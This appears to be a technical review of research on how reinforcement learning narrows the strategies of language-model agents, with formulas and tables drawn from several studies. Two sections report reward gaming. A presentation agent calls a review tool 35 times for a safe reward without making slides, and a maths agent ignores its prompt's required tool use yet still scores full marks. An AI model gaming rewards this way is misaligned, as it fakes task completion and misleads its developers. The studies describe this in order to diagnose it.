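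When a model solves a mathematics problem in one response, only its own mistakes can make it fail. An agent can also fail because of the customers, websites and tools it depends on. If this argument is right, the objective puts more pressure on agents than on mathematics models to drop a slightly less reliable strategy.

### When many policies tie

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without a KL penalty, pass-or-fail scoring gives every policy that always succeeds the same maximum score, whether it uses one strategy or ten. With a small penalty, there is a single best policy, which approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero. The filtered model is the starting model with its failures removed and the relative probabilities of its successes unchanged. If the starting model succeeds by checking the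 records in 30% of runs, succeeds by asking first in 20% and fails in 50%, the filtered model checks the records in 60% of runs and asks first in 40%.

The filtered model scores only slightly higher on the objective than a uniform policy that always checks the records successfully. Their divergences from the starting model are ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, and ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. With β at 0.001, the difference amounts to about 0.0005 of reward, so the uniform policy scores higher if it avoids just one more failure in about 2,000 runs. Dymetman argues that it often will, because a language model can learn to repeat a few correct outputs more easily than it can learn to reproduce the whole range in the right proportions.

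A toy model illustrates the argument. It writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. Each token can depend only on the one before it, so the toy model cannot represent the filtered model. With β at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence. With other settings, the toy model comes much closer to the filtered model but is correct far less often, in one case only 39% of the time, so in this example the collapse greatly improved accuracy.

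Dymetman describes the argument as a qualitative prediction, and it probably applies better to the details of long outputs than to the choice of strategy. An agent may choose between asking a question and looking something up with a single token near the start of the run, and a language model can easily give two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%.

The same point bears on the rival explanation in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which attributes the loss of variety to the direction in which training measures divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also treat the choice of direction as a neglected key to the problem. The usual direction, reverse KL, heavily penalizes a policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target distribution, but penalizes it less for missing some of the likely ones. Forward KL has the opposite bias. GX-Chen and colleagues reply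 that this difference matters only when the model isn't flexible enough to match the target, since a perfect match makes both divergences zero. They also show that switching to a forward KL penalty does not change the odds between equally rewarded runs. The rival explanation therefore applies only when the model cannot represent its target, as in the case Dymetman describes.

Dymetman also tried a version of the toy model that could represent the filtered model exactly. When β was small, training from the starting model still collapsed, but training from the solution for a moderate β collapsed much less. The objective was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the path training took.

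### How the more common strategy pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path for a very simple learner. It has one adjustable number, or logit, zᵢ for each outcome, and chooses outcome i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(z_k).

Training raises the average reward by plain gradient ascent, in steps small enough to treat as continuous. If aᵢ is the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the current average, each logit changes at the rate

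dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ aᵢ.

The factor pᵢ appears because the learner trains on its own samples. An outcome that makes up 30% of the samples contributes to the update one and a half times as often as an outcome that makes up 20%. Subtracting the rates for two outcomes gives the theorem:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ.

Two equally good strategies have the same advantage, which is positive as long as some runs still fail. The more common one is reinforced more often, so its lead over the other grows.

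Take again the starting model that succeeds by checking the records in 30% of runs and by asking first in 20%, and fails in the other 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5, and the logarithm of the ratio between the strategies starts to grow at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Integrating the equations from there gives:

| Runs that fail | Succeed by checking records | Succeed by asking first | Split among successes | Growth rate of log-ratio |
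|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 60:40 | 0.050 |
| 5% | 69.6% | 25.4% | 73:27 | 0.022 |
| 0.5% | 85.9% | 13.6% | 86:14 | 0.004 |
| 0.05% | 94.6% | 5.3% | 95:5 | 0.0004 |

The path also has an exact formula. If w is the difference between the two strategies' shares of successes, which starts at 0.2, then w³/(1 − w²)² grows in proportion to the ratio of successes to failures. The split therefore approaches 100:0 only as the agent's failure rate approaches zero.

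The drift slows as failures disappear, because the advantage of a success equals the failure rate. Going from 5% failures to 0.5% takes about seven times as much training as going from 50% to 5%. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, speeds up the later stages. It does not change the path in this example, because it scales every logit's update by the same factor.

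Training can also favour a common strategy over a better but rarer one for a while. Suppose an agent checks the records in 50% of runs and scores 0.9 each time, asks first in 2% and scores 1, and fails in the remaining 48% and scores 0, for an average of 0.47. Multiplying each strategy's frequency by its margin over the average gives a reinforcement rate of 0.50 × 0.43 = 0.215 for checking the records and 0.02 × 0.53 = 0.011 for asking first. Asking first therefore loses ground initially, even though it scores higher.

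Sinha and colleagues show a similar effect in a grid world with two goals that earn the same reward. Thirty-five paths lead to one goal and seven to the other. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the goal with more paths nearly every time. Similarly, some of an agent's strategies can allow many more sequences of steps than others.

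### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable regardless of the exploration method, entropy bonus or optimization algorithm, but the theorem supports a narrower claim. They propose a modified algorithm, IPS-GRPO, which divides each reward by how common its outcome is.

Reinforcement learning can favour one strategy only if some attempts fail, since nothing changes when every outcome earns the same reward. Two exactly equal strategies also remain equally likely, although the paper is right that random sampling would soon break the tie.

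The result depends on the update rule, too. Plain gradient ascent limits how far the logits move in each step. The natural gradient, an alternative method, limits how much the probabilities change instead. In this example it removes the factor pᵢ from the update, leaving

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = aᵢ − aⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ,

where r is the reward. Equally rewarded strategies now keep their ratio throughout. By the time failures reach 5%, the agent checks the records successfully in 57% of runs and asks first successfully in 38%, which is still 60:40. The abstract of the paper describes this second law, in which the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in rewards, but the theorem in the body is the first one. The second law does produce collapse when rewards differ. It produces none between equally good strategies.

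The path of natural-gradient training also matches GX-Chen's formula. After training time t, each outcome's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r t) and rescaled, which is the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/t. Natural-gradient training therefore passes through the best policies for progressively lighter penalties, while plain gradient ascent leaves this path and passes through less varied policies.

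Adding a KL penalty to the 30/20/50 example eventually returns the split between the two strategies to 60:40, but the more common strategy still pulls ahead first. With β at 0.04, the split reaches about 73:27 when roughly 2% of runs fail, then slowly returns. With β at 0.001, it reaches about 93:7 before turning back, when only about 0.03% of runs fail. GX-Chen's result correctly describes where this training ends, and the mechanism in Sinha's theorem explains how it gets there. If the penalty is light, developers who stop training when the agent still fails in a few percent of runs stop while the split is still widening.

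Real training matches neither rule exactly. A language model has no separate logit for each strategy, and an update that makes one run more likely also affects other runs and other tasks. Clipping limits the relative change in each token's probability, so when the limit applies, a common choice and a rare one can grow by at most the same factor. The theorem shows that the standard objective can favour one of several equally good strategies even without poor exploration, but it gives no estimate of how much narrowing to expect in a deployed agent.

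### Learning from its own successes

The calculations so far use averages, but training uses small batches of runs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that random sampling alone can reduce variety. It treats planning as finding a path through a network whose nodes are states and whose links are permitted steps. A tool-using agent's plan is then a valid sequence of calls.

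Their version of RL gives a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for an incorrect one, without subtracting a group average. They prove that each update is then equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the model has just produced. The correct paths it already tends to produce therefore make up more of its training examples.

Wang and colleagues then consider a model that has stopped making mistakes but continues to train. On average, the updates do not change its logits. But in any one batch, some correct steps appear more often than expected, and the update makes them more likely. Suppose an agent is equally likely to check the records first or ask first, and a batch happens to contain mostly look-ups. The update might move the split to 55:45, whereas a batch with mostly questions might have moved it to 45:55. The average of the two is still even, but in either case the agent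 is less balanced than before, and nothing in the objective restores the balance. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected distance from an even split never falls from one update to the next.

An experiment confirmed this with a very small transformer that found paths in a random network of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training tasks, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 attempts kept falling until it produced only one path for each pair of endpoints. Its accuracy on new pairs also declined as training continued. A KL penalty preserved more paths but limited training accuracy, because it also discouraged good steps to which the starting model gave a low probability.

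GRPO is partly protected from this kind of drift, because groups in which every run succeeds don't change the agent's preferences. The random updates continue only while some groups contain both successes and failures.

Q-learning, a different type of RL, avoids the problem in the same setting. It trains a model to estimate how much reward will follow each action, and the estimate for a good action doesn't depend on how often the model takes it. Wang and colleagues prove that if the model gets feedback on every step and keeps exploring, its estimates for all valid next steps converge to the same value, so training doesn't favour any one of them. But Q-learning failed almost completely when the reward came only at the end of the path. Developers rarely use Q-learning for language models, so the result mainly shows that learning from reward doesn't have to cause narrowing.

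*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes another effect of limited sampling, which it calls selection bias. A correct run can earn a reward only if the model produces it during training, so more probable correct runs are more likely to be rewarded. In a group of eight attempts, a strategy that the agent uses 30% of the time has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, while one that it uses 2% of the time has a 15% chance. If the rare strategy doesn't appear, the update can only favour others.

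Besides the failure to sample rare strategies, they describe a reinforcement bias, in which a correct run gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. This bias alone doesn't narrow the range of strategies. If two correct runs at 30% and 20% both double, they reach 60% and 40%, which is the same ratio. Their proof assumes that training rewards every correct run, and under that assumption it agrees with GX-Chen's result for equal rewards. Of the two biases, only the failure to sample rare strategies changes the balance among correct ones.

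### When entropy falls

Petrenko and colleagues approach the question through policy entropy. For small updates, and assuming that raising the probability of one action does not directly affect the logits of the others, they show that the entropy in a given situation changes approximately in proportion to

−Σ π(a)² A(a) L(a),

where A(a) is the advantage of action a, and L(a) is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. L is positive for the more likely actions and negative for the less likely ones. Entropy therefore tends to fall when the likely actions are also the advantageous ones, and to rise when a likely action does badly or an unlikely one does well.

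The 30/20/50 example goes through both stages. At the start, failure is the most likely outcome and has a negative advantage, so training makes the probabilities more even. Entropy rises from 1.49 bits to 1.56 by the time the failure rate has fallen to a third. After that, the likely outcomes are mostly successes, and entropy falls to 1.08 bits by the time the failure rate reaches 5%. The split between the two good strategies moves away from 60:40 throughout both stages, but a developer who tracked only entropy would see variety appear to increase during the first.

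The formula also implies that a good starting model is more likely to lose entropy, because the actions it prefers are more often right. Petrenko and colleagues note that this applies even to algorithms that use each batch of runs only once. Algorithms such as GRPO, which update several times on the same batch, amplify the effect. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the agent's entropy, while a method that used each batch once removed considerably less.

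Part of the fall in entropy may come from rounding. To apply the clipping rule, the software divides a token's new probability by its old one and limits the update if the ratio has moved too far. Before this division, common training software rounds the two log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Near a log-probability of −3, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/64 apart, a difference of about 1.6% in probability.

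These rounding errors make the computed ratio too high on average. The software takes the exponential of the difference between the two rounded values, and an upward error raises the exponential more than an equal downward error lowers it. A good token whose probability is rising therefore hits the upper limit too early, and a bad token whose probability is falling hits the lower limit too late. Hitting the upper limit too early makes it harder to promote good actions that currently have a low probability.

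Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on AppWorld with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in probability than decreases, entropy collapsed without these changes but rose rapidly with them. They suggest that numerical precision may have caused some of the entropy collapse reported earlier. Such reports therefore aren't evidence about the objective unless the researchers have ruled out rounding as the cause. Petrenko and colleagues also propose two methods, REPO and ADAPO, for holding entropy at a chosen level.

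### When entropy rises and falls in cycles

An agent's entropy doesn't always keep falling during training. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Entropy often fell, rose sharply and fell again, several times in one training run. They contrast this with single-response reasoning tasks, where entropy usually falls early and stays low.

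One explanation divides the cycle into three phases. In the first, the model learns to write valid tool calls. As malformed attempts disappear, probability shifts to a smaller set of valid runs and entropy falls.

The second phase begins because successful and failed runs now look very similar. They contain the same kinds of tool call and much of the same text, so the model represents them internally in nearly the same way. An update that makes a failed run less likely then also makes similar successful runs less likely. Li and colleagues express the net effect on a group of runs as

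average change in log-probability ∝ Σ Aⱼ cⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the advantage of run j and cⱼ measures how strongly an update on that run affects the group as a whole. Suppose one success has an advantage of +1 and a c of 0.2, and one failure has an advantage of −1 and a c of 0.5. The sum is −0.3, so on average both runs become less likely. The lost probability goes to outputs the model had considered unlikely, and entropy rises.

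In the third phase, the runs have become more varied, so updates on failed runs do less damage to successful ones. The probability of successful runs recovers and entropy falls. The runs then grow alike again, which sets up the next rise in entropy.

Petrenko's simplified formula leaves out this kind of interaction by assuming that actions don't affect one another. Petrenko's general theorem includes it, so the two accounts are compatible. Sinha's model also leaves it out, since it gives every outcome its own logit.

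The extra entropy helped the agents little. As it rose, they repeated sentences more often and chose product attributes that did not appear on the page. Li and colleagues found that these habits often persisted after entropy fell, because a run that ended with the right purchase earned its reward even if it contained repetition, so training reinforced the repetition too. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter model's reward on WebShop dropped to zero after a rise in entropy.

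## Studies that found agents narrowing under training

The theory explains how RL can favor one of several good strategies, but it doesn't predict how much variety an agent will lose. Several experiments found large losses. A loss counts as narrowing only if the abandoned behavior was an acceptable way to do the task, and it can be attributed to RL only by comparing the agent with the same model before RL. Some of the most striking results meet only one of these conditions.

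### Visual agents that stopped zooming in

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) studied Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about photographs. It can answer from the whole image, or first call a tool that crops and enlarges part of it. Its developers had already used SFT and RL to teach it to zoom in. Kim and colleagues gave it further RL on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects is higher, and rewarded only correct answers.

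The agent initially used the tool in about 20% of its runs, but in only about 2% by step 80. Meanwhile, its accuracy on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions, rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. When the researchers repeated the training on a different set of 6,000 questions, tool use fell from about 40% to almost zero.

Runs that use the tool are longer, so training might have been penalizing length. To prevent this, the researchers left runs that exceeded the turn limit out of the update instead of scoring them as failures, and used a version of the objective that reduces GRPO's preference for short outputs, but tool use still collapsed.

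They also trained the same starting model in other ways to find out whether zooming in was useful:

| Training | Tool use at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Same reward, tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Extra reward for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

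Depending on the reward, training produced an agent that always zoomed in or one that almost never did. This is some of the best evidence of narrowing in an agent, because both agents started from the same model and their strategies were about equally accurate on average.

But the tool-use rate is an average over all questions. A rate of 20% could mean that the agent zoomed in during one run in five on every question, or during every run on a fifth of the questions. Only the first would be strategic variety as defined here. The results show that the agent gave up a strategy, but not how many strategies it had been using on any one question.

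In another test, Kim and colleagues sampled 50 runs per question at step 40 and measured how much the cropped areas overlapped between runs on the same question, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical crops. The average was 0.554 after ordinary training, 0.557 with the extra reward for tool use and 0.494 with the entropy bonus. The extra reward roughly tripled the number of crops without making the agent look at more varied parts of the image. The test has no figure for the starting model, so it can't show whether RL narrowed the choice of crops. The text the agent wrote before cropping became more repetitive during training, but that could be template collapse across questions, narrowing on each one, or both.

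The researchers think early tool use helps the agent learn even if it later stops using the tool. The entropy bonus raised accuracy only when the tool was available, and using the bonus for only the first 60 steps gave 62.5% accuracy, almost the full benefit. If so, losing the tool does little harm once training is over. But the agent trained with the ordinary reward also fell from 77.6% to 76.7% on a second spatial test, so whether the loss matters may depend on the test questions.

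Another agent, with tools for reading text, detecting objects and outlining regions, also used its tools less and less during RL on questions about medical images. By contrast, *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that used tools in about 20–35% of its runs throughout GRPO training.

### Skipping a tool that the prompt required

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code. ReTool is an existing method. TACA, which the paper introduces, stops training from penalizing tool calls on balance, compares the rewards of runs with and without tools, and retrains the model on its earlier successful calls. The table covers the first 100 training steps, with 25,600 runs for each method:

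| | ReTool | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.17% | 48.09% |
| Runs that used the tool | 1.49% | 75.76% |
| Correct runs that used the tool | 0.84% | 87.34% |
| Tool calls attempted | 730 | 54,924 |

Training accuracy alone would not have shown much difference between the two agents. The prompt told the model to run code at least once before answering, but the reward checked only the final answer, so an agent could break its instructions by answering directly and still get full marks. The ReTool agent abandoned the only strategy the prompt allowed, rather than settling on one of several acceptable ones.

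Using the tool was also a poor strategy at first. When the researchers gave the untrained model the tool prompt, its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.96% to 5.51%. After training, the TACA agent averaged 33.24% and the ReTool agent 28.59%, about the same as a model trained without tools (28.33%). RL may therefore have favored direct answers because they worked better at the time, leaving the agent too little practice with code to learn that it could work even better. TACA changes several things at once, so its higher accuracy doesn't show exactly how much the tool helped.

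These figures also don't include the starting model's rate of tool use. If the ReTool agent had started by using the tool in half its runs, it could have continued at that rate for only three of the 100 steps before exceeding the reported average. So either the agent stopped using the tool almost immediately, or the starting model rarely used it and there was little variety for training to remove.

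The paper explains how training can penalize tool calls even when most runs succeed. Suppose three runs each write one program and then answer correctly. In a fourth, the program keeps failing, so the agent writes five programs and then answers incorrectly. The successful runs contain six turns in total, and so does the failed one. The algorithm under study, a multi-turn version of GRPO, averages rewards over turns, so each success has an advantage of +1 and the failure has an advantage of −1. If every program is 20 tokens long, tool calls receive a total credit of 60 − 100 = −40. In general,

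total tool credit ∝ m₊ − m₋,

where m₊ and m₋ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect runs.

Failed programs often lead to this kind of retrying. In tests of a 3-billion-parameter model, the next turn contained another tool call 89.4% of the time if the first program failed, compared with 11.9% if it worked. Averaging the objective over tokens also gives long runs more weight. Tool credit was negative in 80.8% of batches with this weighting, but in 8.2% when every run counted equally.

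However, that model kept using tools at about the same rate during training, while more of its calls failed. Negative credit therefore doesn't always make an agent abandon its tools, and the analysis doesn't fully explain what happened under ReTool.

### An agent that only reviewed its slides

Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce business presentations using 14 tools for tasks such as searching the web, writing an outline, creating slides and reviewing the deck. After 200 steps of GRPO, its average quality score rose from 0.544 to 0.724, and it completed 95.8% of the presentations, up from 70.8%. By step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns, made no slides and scored 0.

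The agent earned 0.01 for each successful tool call, plus a reward for any improvement in the deck's quality. Tools that create or edit slides could fail, and training penalized failures. The review tool always reported success, even when there was nothing to review, so the agent could call it 35 times and earn a small, safe reward of 0.35 without doing the task.

This is reward exploitation, because a presentation with no slides is unacceptable. A narrowed agent would still make presentations, but might always research the topic before writing an outline, even when the brief already contained the facts. A complete deck with a quality of 0.72 would have earned about twice as much reward as the review loop, from the improvement in quality alone.

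Kumar and Arunachalam blame the narrowing on the bonus for successful calls, the lack of a KL penalty and the use of only two attempts per prompt. When the two attempts in a group have different scores, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of +1 and −1. A harmless review that scores higher than a failed attempt to make a slide therefore counts as much as a large improvement in quality.

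The average training reward rose from about −0.95 in the first 50 steps to around −0.1 after step 500, which looked like progress. At step 300 the rewards still varied a lot, which the researchers first took as a sign of healthy variety. When they tested the agent from that step, it took two useful actions and then reviewed the deck for the remaining 33 turns.

### Repetition within a run

Agents can also repeat themselves within a single run, as distinct from using the same strategy across runs. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a customer-dialogue agent trained with plain GRPO. About 70% of its dialogues contained an exact repeat of an earlier tool call. Of those dialogues, 77–84% hit the 16-turn limit, compared with 27–41% of the others. Repeating the same call is rarely useful. Without a figure for the starting model, it is unclear whether GRPO caused the repetition.

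RL can also greatly reduce repetition. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), agents working in a computer terminal made between 34.9 and 48.1 exact repetitions per run after SFT, but only 1.0 to 1.2 after RL with GRPO. The share of errors after which they retried the identical command fell from about half to less than 1%.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) tracks a model that assigns parts of a task to other models and tools. Without a reward for diversity, the number of different tools it used per run dropped quickly and then stayed low. The paper interprets this as the agent settling on one dominant path, but an agent could use two tools per run and still choose a different pair each time. Comparing separate runs of the same task gives more direct evidence. For example, Fu and colleagues' household agent took the same route in seven of eight runs.

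### Giving the same wrong answer again

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, tested what happens when a user tells a model that its answer is wrong and asks for another. They compared existing models before and after single-turn RL, in which the model gets one attempt per question, and measured the share of answers that differed from all its earlier ones:

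| Training method | Model size (parameters) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The share fell in every case. Because the methods were applied to different models, the table doesn't show which method does the most damage.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model themselves, using single-turn RL on mathematics problems. Of the questions the trained model got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times on nearly 70%. There is no equivalent figure for the model before training, so this result doesn't show how much RL changed its behavior.

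Most of the answers that disappeared were probably wrong too, since a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer. The agent lost the ability to try something else after a failure, rather than a range of acceptable answers. This is a different problem from narrowing, but it matters in any conversation where a user can object.

Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to low entropy. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), the chance that two independent attempts match is

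Σ q(y)² ≥ exp(−H),

where H is the entropy of its answers, here measured with natural logarithms. As entropy falls, this minimum rises. For five independent attempts to match 70% of the time, the model would have to give its favorite answer with a probability of about 93%. But the attempts in this test were not independent, because the model could see its earlier answers and may simply have copied them.

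Changing the training task reduced the repetition. The researchers let the model make up to five attempts during RL and told it to try again after each wrong one. The 3-billion-parameter model then solved 88.5% of the test problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-turn RL. With a penalty for repeated answers, the share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. The repetition is therefore avoidable under RL, and may come largely from training that gives the model no practice at second attempts.

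### Fewer answers, even to unsolved questions

Most measurements of lost variety come from models that solve a problem in a single response. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tracked the loss during training instead of only comparing the first and last versions of a model. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. As training went on, they counted the questions each model had solved at least once and the different final answers it had given, and compared these totals with those from the same number of attempts by the starting model.

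The model undergoing RL solved questions faster at first, but the starting model eventually solved more. The RL run also produced fewer different answers in total. That total included answers from early in training, when the model had barely changed, so it probably understates how narrow the later versions became.

The number of different answers also fell on questions the model had not yet solved. Training on those questions can't explain the fall, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and the KL penalty only pulls the model back toward its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones, because updates that make the model more certain on questions it can answer also make it more certain on questions it can't. The two averages may cover somewhat different questions, since the trained model and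 the starting model don't solve the same ones, but their explanation fits the earlier point that an update to one run also affects other tasks.

The missing answers to unsolved questions were all wrong, by definition, but losing them still matters because a model that tries fewer answers is less likely to find the right one. On solved questions, a drop in the number of different answers may only mean that the model makes fewer mistakes. Neither count measures variety in strategy, since correct solutions that use different methods have the same final answer.

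The trained Qwen model also gave varied answers to the same question. Midway through training, eight independent attempts at an unsolved question produced 4.8 different answers on average, and eight attempts at a solved question produced 2.3. If low entropy alone caused the repetition that Liu and colleagues found, these answers should have varied much less. The models and problems differ, but the contrast suggests that models repeat their earlier answers partly because they can see them.

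### Losing correct solutions

Lee and colleagues provide better evidence about acceptable alternatives because they count approaches only among correct solutions. They compared each model before and after GRPO, on problems with at least three confirmed workable approaches. Every set of correct solutions contains at least one approach, which makes the falls they found look modest. If we count only approaches beyond the first, the smaller model lost 40% of its variety and the larger lost 20%. The narrowing came with a large benefit, as accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems nearly doubled in both models, from 15.2% to 27.8% and from 19.1% to 37.1%.

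In text-to-SQL experiments by Moussa and colleagues, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%. But with 128 attempts, two of the standard methods solved only 68–69% of the questions, while the starting model solved 73.6%. On balance, these methods lost every correct query for about one question in 20, which is more serious than going from three correct queries to one.

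*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, 2026) found that correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems had 15% less varied wording after GRPO than after fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions. The difference held across three training runs per method and after adjusting for length. This result is harder to interpret than the previous ones because it compares two trained models and because wording is a poor guide to strategy.

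*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates the effects of successive training stages. In one family of models, RL removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics. In another, SFT removed 64% before RL began, and RL then increased diversity on most tasks. Anyone comparing only the base and final models would have attributed the loss from SFT to RL. The study measured diversity in text, so its figures may include changes in wording.

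No known study published in 2026 measures a frontier model's strategic variety before and after RL. The largest model covered here with before-and-after figures has 32 billion parameters, and those figures measure repeated answers rather than strategies. Outsiders would struggle to make the comparison because they would need the version of the model from just before RL, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely release.

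## Studies that found variety kept or widened

Some researchers argue that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, and that imitating example runs during SFT causes most of the loss of variety. If they are right, developers who want varied agents should look first at those runs. The evidence comes from experiments that train the same model with each method, follow a model through each stage of training, or change the SFT while keeping the RL the same.

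### The same questions, learned by imitation and by RL

Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the same 200 questions, which require a search tool. They trained one copy by SFT on a single example run per question. They trained the other by GRPO, with eight attempts at each question, a reward of 1 for the right answer and a KL penalty. The choice of questions therefore can't explain a difference between the copies.

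Half of the training questions compare two things named in the question, so the agent can search for each one separately. The other half need two searches in order, because the agent needs the first result to know what to search for next. The search tool picks the best match from ten paragraphs, two of which contain the needed facts.

The researchers then tested each model on 100 new questions of the linked kind, with 64 runs per question and at most five rounds of interaction in each run:

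| | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct lists of queries per question | 40.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |
| Share of lists absent from the starting model's runs | – | 83.9% | 97.7% |
| Success in a single run | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Questions solved at least once in 64 runs | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The number of query lists rose slightly under RL and fell by almost two thirds under SFT. The RL agent solved five questions that the starting model never solved, and lost one. The SFT agent gained three and lost seven. The RL agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent missed, and the SFT agent solved one that the RL agent missed.

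Zhai and colleagues also measured the starting model's perplexity on the trained agents' successful runs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, and it is lower for text the model is more likely to write. The RL agent's runs had a perplexity of 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning, compared with 2.73 and 3.93 for the SFT agent's runs, so RL had stayed closer to what the starting model would have written.

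On the five newly solved questions, the starting model usually found the right first paragraph and then went wrong, for example by rephrasing the original question or taking the wrong name from the paragraph. The RL agent began with nearly the same search but copied the right name into its next search. The researchers conclude that RL shifts probability toward existing strategies that tend to lead to correct answers, while SFT replaces the model's strategies with a narrow expert pattern.

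### Weaknesses of the search experiment

The numbers of questions gained and lost are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the RL agent's 5 to 1 against the starting model would occur about 22% of the time (two-sided sign test). The corresponding figures are about 34% for the SFT agent's 3-to-7 split against the starting model and about 2% for the 9-to-1 split between the RL and SFT agents. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that RL left the agent able to solve more questions than SFT did, but weak evidence that either agent differs from the starting model.

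The paper's confidence intervals don't remove this problem, because they come from resampling the 64 attempts on the same 100 questions and so don't account for chance in which questions were chosen. Even without that source of uncertainty, the interval for RL's gains (2 to 8 questions) overlaps the interval for its losses (1 to 5). The lead also depends on when training stopped. After 850 of the 1,000 updates, the RL agent solved 78 questions, only one more than the starting model.

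The count of query lists has a different weakness, which is that it includes failed runs. The RL agent succeeded in about 21 of its 64 runs per question, so at least 24 of its 45.5 lists must come only from failed runs. For the starting model, the same calculation gives a minimum of nearly 17 lists. The whole increase from 40.1 to 45.5 lists could come from failed runs.

The count treats reworded queries as new, so it probably also exaggerates the gap between RL and SFT. The SFT examples all followed a template in which the agent searches for the exact title of the paragraph it needs. An agent that learns to do this will produce few distinct queries even if it follows the same plan as the others.

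The RL agent also didn't become more reliable on these questions and still failed in two thirds of its runs. In the theory of narrowing, a common strategy pulls ahead of an equally good one as failures disappear, so this result gives little indication of how much variety would survive in an agent that succeeds nearly every time. SFT did better than RL on the comparison questions, however. It raised single-run success from 18.6% to 39.8%, while RL raised it to 27.8%.

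### Diversity after each stage of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows the open Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage. Two lines of 7-billion-parameter models, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then RL. A third line, RL-Zero, applies RL directly to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the embeddings of the answers were. The table shows the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

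| Model line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

RL accounts for only 5 of the 66 points of diversity that Instruct lost, and it raised diversity in Think. Since both lines used the same RL method, the study attributes the difference to the state of each model when RL began, by which point Think had little diversity left.

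Training a model to imitate examples, as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, can also restore variety. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Think's SFT examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a broader range of sources, so the breadth of the examples seems to matter more than the use of imitation.

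The averages don't show the 37% loss on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), which occurred in Instruct's RL stage. According to the study, this happened because rewarding the correct answer concentrates probability on the most common way of reaching it.

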